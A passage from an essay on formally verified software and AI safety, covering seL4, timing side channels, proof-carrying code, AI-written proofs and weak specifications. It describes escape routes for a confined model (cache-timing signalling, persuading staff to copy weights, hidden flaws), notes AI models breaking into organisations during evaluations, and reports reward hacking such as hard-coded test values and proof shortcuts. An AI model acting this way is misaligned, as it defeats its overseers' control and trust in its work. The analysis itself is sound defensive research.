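
For the next version, 17.0.0, developers examined code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations, and fixed more problems in unverified ones. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. Attempts to prove a new configuration correct had already exposed several of the flaws fixed in version 16.0.0.

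In CompCert, the three distributed systems and seL4, the proved code has held up very well, and nearly all the known failures come from what the proofs assumed or left out. The known failures may not be representative, because people look for bugs where they expect them, and an attacker who finds one may not report it. But Csmith tested all of CompCert in the same way, and the proved part still did far better than the corresponding part of other compilers.

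### Leaks through timing

A program can also learn a secret without reading any memory it isn't allowed to read. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that programs may share. Suppose a cache has 64 sections and a spy program fills them all with its own data. Another program then uses its secret to choose which entry to read from a table. That read pushes some of the spy program's data out of one section. The spy program then rereads all its data and times each read. The slow read shows which section changed.

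Each round reveals one of 64 possibilities, or 6 bits. A perfect version of this attack could transfer a 256-bit cryptographic key in 43 rounds, which would take less than a twentieth of a second at 1,000 rounds a second. Copying 1,000 gigabytes of weights at the same rate would take about 42 years, so for AI systems the more urgent danger is to keys and short messages. A model inside a sandbox could also use the effect deliberately to signal to a program outside it on the same machine.

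seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't rule this out. It relies on a description of the processor that leaves out how long instructions take, and the proof can cover only the leaks that the description can express. A faster proof language wouldn't change this.

Researchers are working on "time protection", which divides caches and similar hardware among programs so that one can't affect another's timing. Part of proving that it works is showing that seL4's C code touches only addresses in the right partition, as Liang (2025) explains in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. seL4's existing proof shows that the code computes the right results, but this isn't enough because two programs can compute the same result while touching different memory. The work was still unfinished in June 2026, when Sison presented the remaining obstacles in *Clearing roadblocks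 to Time Protection verification for seL4*.

### Harm through permitted channels

An AGI could do great harm without breaking any rule meant to contain it, such as "the model can send text only to this screen". It could persuade an employee to copy its weights, give a politician bad advice, or write a useful program with a hidden flaw that its owners then install. Proving that the rule holds doesn't establish what people will do after reading the text.

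The helicopter shows why this objection is serious. Its camera software was expendable, because the mission program could ignore any nonsense it sent and the aircraft could keep flying. In an AI system, the untrusted component is the one people want to use. A developer could make the interface very narrow by allowing only "yes" or "no" answers, but then hardly anybody would pay for the system. The more open-ended the answers are, the harder it is for another program to check them.

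People also set the permissions. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Verifying the sandbox code would probably have done little to prevent this unless the proof had also covered the configuration.

Defenders of partial verification can reply that a proved boundary still removes whole classes of failure. If the proof's assumptions hold, a confined model can't exploit a bug in the boundary to overwrite the logs, read another user's files or disable the shutdown switch. It has to work through channels that people chose, and they can record the traffic, limit its volume, and review requests for anything dangerous.

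How much a perfect software boundary reduces risk depends on how easily a model can abuse the permitted channels. Suppose a hostile model has a 30 per cent chance of escaping through a software flaw and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of talking its way out. A perfect boundary reduces the total risk from 37 to 10 per cent. If the chance of talking its way out is 90 per cent, the same boundary reduces the total only from 93 to 90 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures for an AGI, and the chance of it talking its way out could grow as systems become more persuasive.

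People may also trust the proof too much. If developers give a model more access because its sandbox is "verified", they could lose more safety than the proof gained. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of persuasion, a developer who relaxed other precautions until that chance reached 40 per cent would be slightly worse off than with no proof.

The objection is a good reason not to call an AGI safe just because its kernel has been verified, but it doesn't support writing the whole system in a new language, since nobody can yet specify "never manipulates people" in any language. C and Rust are fast enough for the requirements people can already specify, such as those in the table of components, and tools exist for proving properties of programs written in them.

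## Experiments: AI systems that write code together with its proof

Verifying only the critical components leaves less to prove. Developers can also let a stranger or an AI system write both the code and its proof, then check the proof before running the code. They would not have to trust the author. The author could write the fastest code it can, in whatever language suits the machine, as long as the proof is valid.

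### Proof-carrying code

The idea dates from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted to let users install small programs inside an operating-system kernel, where one bad memory access can crash the machine. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the user sends machine code together with a proof that the code obeys it. Necula and Lee called this package proof-carrying code.

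In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry consists of a tag and a data word. It runs a user's code with the address of that user's entry in register `r0`. The code may read both words, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't 0. This program adds 1 to the data word when the policy allows it (the original is in assembly):

```
tag  := memory[r0]
data := memory[r0 + 8]
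if tag = 0 then stop
memory[r0 + 8] := data + 1
```

When the kernel receives the program, it does the following:

1. It goes through the instructions from last to first and collects what must be true for each one to be safe. A read needs a readable address and a write needs a writable one. A test such as `if tag = 0` limits when the later requirements apply.
2. It combines these requirements into one formula. Here the formula is that, given what the policy promises, `r0` and `r0 + 8` are readable, and `r0 + 8` is writable whenever the tag isn't 0.
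3. It checks that the supplied proof really proves this formula.
4. If so, it runs the code at full speed, with no further checks.

If the programmer had left out the third line, the formula would require `r0 + 8` to be writable whatever the tag was. The policy doesn't guarantee that, so there would be no valid proof. The programmer couldn't attach a proof about some safer program either, because the kernel works out the formula from the code it receives. The proof checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds to check this program's proof.

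Necula and Lee timed the method on packet filters, which select the incoming network packets that an application should receive. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly, with 8 to 47 instructions each. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds on a 175 MHz processor, and the kernel had to do it only once per filter.

The standard filters of the time ran in an interpreter that checked memory accesses, and they were about ten times slower than the proved filters. For one of the four filters, the time saved made up for the proof check after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the researchers' network. The proved filters were only about 25 per cent faster than filters with checks inserted into their machine code, so it took 28,000 packets, or about half a minute of traffic, to make up for the proof check.

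In 1996, hand-tuned assembly could already carry a proof without losing any speed. But these filters had no loops, and the proofs covered only memory safety and termination, so a filter that picked out the wrong packets would still have passed the check.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

Finding each of these proofs took 5 to 10 seconds when the programmer didn't have to help, thousands of times as long as checking it. If each step of a proof offers 50 possible moves, a 20-step proof is one of about 10³⁴ possible sequences, but a checker has to look at only 20 moves. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

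Proof checking suits AI models, which often guess well but are unreliable. If only one in a hundred of a model's proofs is valid and each check takes a minute, finding a valid one takes about 100 minutes on average, and the failures do no harm. A model that wrote unproved code with the same success rate would be useless, because nobody could tell which program was correct.

The specification matters more when the code's author is untrusted. Many programs satisfy any given specification. An honest programmer will usually choose one that also does what the user had in mind, but a hostile author can search for the most harmful program that the specification allows.

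### The vericoding benchmark

In vericoding, a person writes a specification of what a particular program must do, and an AI model generates both the program and a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification. This is more ambitious than Necula and Lee's work, which used the same safety policy for every packet filter.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications to test this. The specifications came from collections of verified programs, from programming exercises, and from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The team also wrote some new tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. Where a source included a program and proof, the team deleted both and left blanks for the model to fill in.

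AI models translated many of the specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. Quality checks reduced the number of specifications from 3,029 to 2,334 in Dafny, from 2,334 to 2,166 in Verus, and from 7,141 to 6,368 in Lean.

One of the large-number tasks resembles the binary adder in the section on machine learning. The model has to write a function that takes two lists of bits and returns a third whose value is the sum of the other two. The specification also requires every element of the result to be 0 or 1. Without that condition, a function could add each pair of digits without carrying, so [1] plus [1] would give [2], which has the right value but isn't a binary number.

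Nine models each had five attempts per task, or ten for the large-number tasks. After each failure, the model received the error messages and could change both the program and the proof.

A model can sometimes get a file past a verifier without solving the task, so Bursuc and colleagues took precautions:

- They rejected solutions that contained commands for skipping a proof. In Lean, for example, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, `assume(false)` tells the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows.
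- They let models fill in only the blanks, so that no model could replace the specification with one that is always true.
- In Dafny and Verus, they marked some definitions in the specification as usable only in proofs. This made it harder for a model to use the specification's own definition as its program.

They also worried that a model might comment out the specification between two blanks by opening a comment in the first and closing it in the second, but no model did this.

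| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

The figures in the last column come from Tegmark's talk. A task counts as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so the figures are higher than any single model achieved. The Lean row excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which 41.8 per cent were solved by at least one model.

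According to the talk, the success rate on the easier task of proving existing programs correct also rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The 68 per cent is the score of a single model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96 per cent again combines several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89 per cent, so the single-model failure rate fell from 32 to 11 per cent, which is still rapid progress.

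### Why the rates don't rank the languages

The tasks differed in difficulty even when they started from the same source, so the results don't show that Dafny is three times as good as Lean for AI-written proofs. Dafny has unlimited integers, but a Verus program has to use Rust's fixed-width integers, so the model must also prove that no number overflows. A Verus solution takes more work partly because it proves more about code that runs fast.

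A group of 603 tasks based on NumPy's documentation also lowered Lean's average considerably. Bursuc and colleagues wrote them in a format that relies on a new Lean feature, and the nine models together solved only 7.6 per cent of them. If NumPy-based tasks are left out of both averages, Lean rises to about 33 per cent and Verus falls to about 40. On the large-number tasks, Lean scored higher than Verus, at 12.9 per cent against 4.8.

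The models had probably seen far less verified code in Verus than in Dafny, since Verus is newer. Most of the Lean they had seen was mathematics. The models also couldn't make full use of one of Lean's advantages in the test. A person writing a Lean proof can see after every step what remains to be proved, but the models saw this only after each complete attempt.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. In these cases the proofs were valid, but the models had solved a different and often easier task than the one intended.

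Most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. It is good evidence that ordinary AI models could write short verified programs in 2025, but weak evidence about whether they could write whole verified systems.

### Larger programs

Other tests from the same period show that the proof was usually the hard part. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the 189 Lean tasks in VERINA but completed a proof for only 4.9 per cent. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, wrote annotated C functions for the VeriFast verifier, which accepted only 31.4 per cent of 2,727 attempts. The rate was 24.6 per cent when the models received a description in ordinary English and 39.9 per cent with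 the most complete formal description.

These models are old now, and a model does better when the software around it breaks up the work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* also covers VeriStruct, which plans a whole data-structure module before it writes the proofs. VeriStruct verified 128 of 129 functions and 10 of 11 modules.

Since then, AI systems have produced much larger proofs. As described earlier, AI agents ported the CompCert compiler to Lean and verified GPU kernels from open-source projects. Lean FRO reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs, with a 39,000-line proof. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

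The cost has also fallen for individual programmers. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer describes writing a decoder for Zstandard, a compression format, in Lean. The decoder relies on a table of states. Each state stands for a symbol, such as a letter, and leads to a range of possible next states. The programmer wanted to prove four things about any table that the program builds:

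- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has as many states as its probability requires.
- No state leads outside the table.
- For any symbol and any next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

Several AI models could prove all this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They first had to change the programmer's code, because some of it was in an imperative style that makes Lean proofs harder.

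### A library that AI agents ported and proved

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns zlib, a compression library that a huge number of programs use. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Kim Morrison of Lean FRO had Claude, a general-purpose model without special training in proofs, convert it to Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem covers all data shorter than 1 gigabyte and every compression level:

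decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

The blogger kirancodes then tried to break the result, which is called lean-zip. As described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and asked a Claude agent to look for bugs. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but two bugs elsewhere or in parts without proofs.

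One bug was in lean-zip's unverified code for reading ZIP archives. If a 156-byte archive listed the size of its data as several exabytes, the program would crash when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If a program requests 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read a whole file into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

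These results match what testers found in CompCert and in verified distributed systems. The proved code withstood testing, although the agent's tools were better at finding crashes and memory errors than wrong output. The runtime bug matters more for premise 5, the claim that no existing language offers both proof and speed, because fast Lean programs depend on low-level code outside the proof. An attacker could reach a flaw in that code through a verified program.

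### Signal

Tegmark said in his 2025 talk that his team was verifying Signal, which would be the first formally verified messaging app. In April 2026, Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which Tegmark works with, announced a public project called Signal Shot. Its aim is to verify both the Signal protocol and the Rust code that implements it (de Moura 2026, *Lean*).

Tegmark (2026) sets out the stages in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*. The participants first prove that an abstract version of the protocol is secure against a specified attacker. Separately, they translate individual Rust functions into Lean with Aeneas and prove that each one computes the right result. They then have to connect the two sets of proofs. Finally, they cover how the app manages conversations and combines several protocols. Humans write the specifications. AI agents can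 write the proofs, which Lean checks and people review for readability.

A function from curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library for the Curve25519 mentioned earlier, shows what such a specification looks like. The library stores a large number in five 64-bit words, *a*₀ to *a*₄, which together represent

*a*₀ + 2⁵¹*a*₁ + 2¹⁰²*a*₂ + 2¹⁵³*a*₃ + 2²⁰⁴*a*₄

Some calculations can leave the words too large for the next calculation. The function makes them smaller without changing the number's remainder when divided by the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Its specification therefore requires the output to have the same remainder as the input, and the output and each of its five words to stay below certain limits. Without the limits, a function that returned its input unchanged would meet the specification.

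The project is far from finished. In April 2026, Tegmark was asking for help with missing specifications and proofs. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography* describes a related effort to verify the same library with Verus. This progress page lists 607 functions, of which 84 have specifications and 43 have complete proofs, but it is undated and may be out of date.

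Signal's engineers already use proofs in their daily work. Whenever they change the code of a new protocol designed to withstand quantum computers, a system rechecks proofs about that code, such as a proof that the program can't stop unexpectedly with an error. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, these proofs cover only the core of the protocol's code, and verifying all of Signal's code is "still some distance away".

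Signal Shot is a good test of the untrusted-generator approach because its developers start with existing, fast Rust code instead of choosing a convenient language. But the Beneficial AI Foundation sometimes has to modify the Rust code of curve25519-dalek before Aeneas can translate it. The foundation records the changes, and somebody then has to either confirm that they don't matter or use the modified code in the app.

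### Scoring speed as well as correctness

The vericoding benchmark does not score programs on speed. Amazon's specification for matching wildcards, described earlier, was clear but could be very slow to run. A model would get full marks whether it turned that specification into a program or wrote Amazon's much faster loop. If developers train models on such scores, the models may learn to write slow programs, since those are often easier to prove correct.

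The right test would accept only programs with valid proofs and then rank them by running time. GPT-6 Astra's work on the Lean version of CompCert came close to this test, but the model started with a complete verified compiler.

Starting from scratch is harder. The Zstandard decoder on ImperialViolet was about ten times slower than the usual command-line program. Its author called it a toy and hadn't set out to make it fast, so the result doesn't measure what an AI could achieve.

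The same programmer also tried having AI models write optimised Arm assembly and prove it equivalent to Lean functions. This would be close to ideal, because a model could try any optimisation and the proof would catch every functional mistake. It worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor the models could get it to work for anything larger. One of the tool's own small examples needed more memory than the programmer's computer had.

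In the zlib project, as de Moura describes it, a simple, slow program serves as the specification, and the AI writes a faster one and proves that the two give the same results. Work on the fast version was still under way in February 2026. Amazon's engineers did something similar by hand. An advantage of this approach is that people can run the slow program to see whether it does what they want.

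### Specifications that ask for too little

AI systems often find ways to pass a test without doing the job. Anthropic used a group of AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux, but de Moura says it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy the tests. He adds that nobody can game a proof this way, because it covers every input. That is true, but an AI can still exploit a weak specification.

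The theorem about lean-zip is an example. Taken alone, it would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged, because it doesn't require the compressed output to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read. Lean-zip does compress data, and it passed zlib's tests, but this theorem doesn't prove either.

The four conditions on the Zstandard table also leave gaps. Shuffling the rows of a correct table would preserve all four, but the decoder would then turn most files into nonsense. The theorem also covers only the tables that the function produces, so a function that never produced one would satisfy it. The standard for the format includes three sample tables, and the programmer also ran ordinary tests against them, which would catch either mistake.

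Researchers have started to measure how strong specifications are. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes Clover, an earlier project that compares a program, its formal annotations and its English description with each other. It showed that a model could score well on benchmarks by exploiting weak specifications unless somebody checked for this. *VerusEval* (2026) tests more than whether the verifier accepts AI-written Verus specifications.

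A simple way to check a specification is to put deliberate mistakes in the program and see whether the specification rules them out. For `Largest`, the faulty versions could return the first element, the smallest element, or the largest plus one. If one of them still passes, the specification needs another condition. This check can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of, such as a limit on running time.

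### Hidden assumptions and faulty checkers

A proof that looks valid may also rest on something nobody has proved. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a case in libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen that was partly verified in F*. According to Symbolic Software, the code that expands compressed numbers in ML-KEM was right but its specification contained a wrong formula, so a proof that the two matched should have failed. F* missed the mismatch because the build instructions made it accept that module without proof, yet a status page listed the module as verified.

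This is one side's account in a dispute, and it isn't about AI-written code, but an AI that has to produce an accepted proof could do the same thing. Bursuc and colleagues had to scan for such shortcuts, and someone who receives millions of lines of proof can't look for them by eye. Software can find them, though, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and users can reject a proof that relies on anything unexpected.

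The security company Trail of Bits showed why this list matters. Its *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short Lean proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Anthropic had recently announced a genuine 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem.

The short proof exploits a function that cuts a piece out of a string. When the piece would start at an impossibly large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean has a command that settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the answer. The proof used the definition to show that the piece was empty and the compiled code to show that it wasn't. Lean could then derive any theorem from that contradiction.

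Lean's core proof checker was not at fault. The command that runs compiled code adds an axiom to the list, where a careful user would have seen it. The developers fixed the memory error within hours of the report and the disagreement between the two versions within five days.

Still, this is an example of the risk described earlier. When Lean replaces a slow definition with fast code and proofs are allowed to rely on that code, a mismatch between the two can make a false theorem look true.

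The core checker could also contain a bug, and an AI that tries millions of proofs is more likely than a person to hit it by accident. One defence is to check each proof with several checkers written by different people, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. De Moura's *Lean* lists checkers for Lean proofs written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Writing several versions of a small checker is feasible, but doing the same for the large translator and solver behind Dafny or Verus would be much harder.

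### When the same AI writes the specification

If proofs become easy to produce, writing specifications will take most of the effort, and developers will be tempted to hand that to AI as well. Suppose a user asks for the largest element of a list, and the AI thinks the user means the element with the largest absolute value. It writes a specification, a program and a proof based on this misunderstanding. The checker accepts the proof, but for the list [−9, 4] the program returns −9 instead of 4.

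An AI that is good at programming may still get the specification wrong. On VERINA, o3 wrote correct specifications for only 52.3 per cent of the tasks, well below its rate for correct code. Newer models are probably better, but a proof won't show which of their specifications are wrong. A hostile AI could also leave out a requirement on purpose, such as the rule that a cryptographic routine's running time must not depend on the key.

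de Moura argues that trying to prove something exposes wrong assumptions, and this does happen. Sergey's group used a Lean tool called Veil to verify a protocol that lets several computers agree on a value. In doing so, it discovered an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of the same protocol, which two other tools had missed. But proof exposes a wrong assumption only if it conflicts with something else. A specification and a program that share a misunderstanding agree perfectly.

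CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, avoids this problem by comparing the model's specification with a hidden one. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) explains that the benchmark also excludes specifications that give away the program or that a trivial program would satisfy. Models in 2025 performed poorly on it. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no hidden specification to compare with, so a person has to read the one the AI wrote. Signal Shot requires humans to write the specifications, which is slower but prevents the untrusted AI from defining what counts as correct.

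For an AGI, the rule would help only with requirements that people know how to write down. If an AI wrote its own definition of "safe" and then proved that it met this definition, it would have shown very little.

### What cheap proofs do to the choice of language

Proofs that take little effort weaken premise 5 even for large programs, because an AI doesn't need a language that is pleasant for people. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a process of this kind, in which developers write new algorithms for the company's cryptographic library in safe Rust and prove them correct in Lean, using Aeneas to translate the Rust into Lean. According to Lean FRO, Microsoft engineer Son Ho says the team now verifies code faster than it can write it.

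A new language would also have no existing code for AI models to learn from. Bursuc and colleagues give a shortage of examples as one reason models did worse in Verus than in Dafny, even though Verus builds on an existing language, Rust. The designers could have an AI write the examples, but that takes time, which people who fear a race say they lack.

However, the choice of language still affects how much an AI can prove and how much people have to take on trust. In the experiments, the models had to rewrite imperative Lean code before they could prove things about it, and they made little progress with assembly. Google's developers are building a tool called Anneal that lets AI agents write Lean specifications in the comments of Rust code. It is aimed at `unsafe` code, where Rust's own checks are weakest, and for some of that code developers can state an assumption and skip the proof.

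De Moura thinks the choice of platform matters more than ever. He argues that an AI needs to see what remains to be proved after each step, as it can in Lean. A tool like Dafny mostly reports success or failure, and its proofs may break when somebody updates the solver. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Dafny also had by far the highest success rate in the vericoding benchmark. But those tasks were short, and fragile proofs cause more trouble in a large program that keeps changing. Amazon's engineers had this problem with Dafny.

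Both positions can be right, because they concern different choices. When proofs are easy to produce, it matters less whether anyone invents a language that is pleasant, provable and fast, and more which existing tools developers combine. For code that has to be fast, Rust with proofs in Lean currently looks like the best choice. Its main weakness is the translation between the two, and proving that translation correct would probably be a better use of effort than designing another language.
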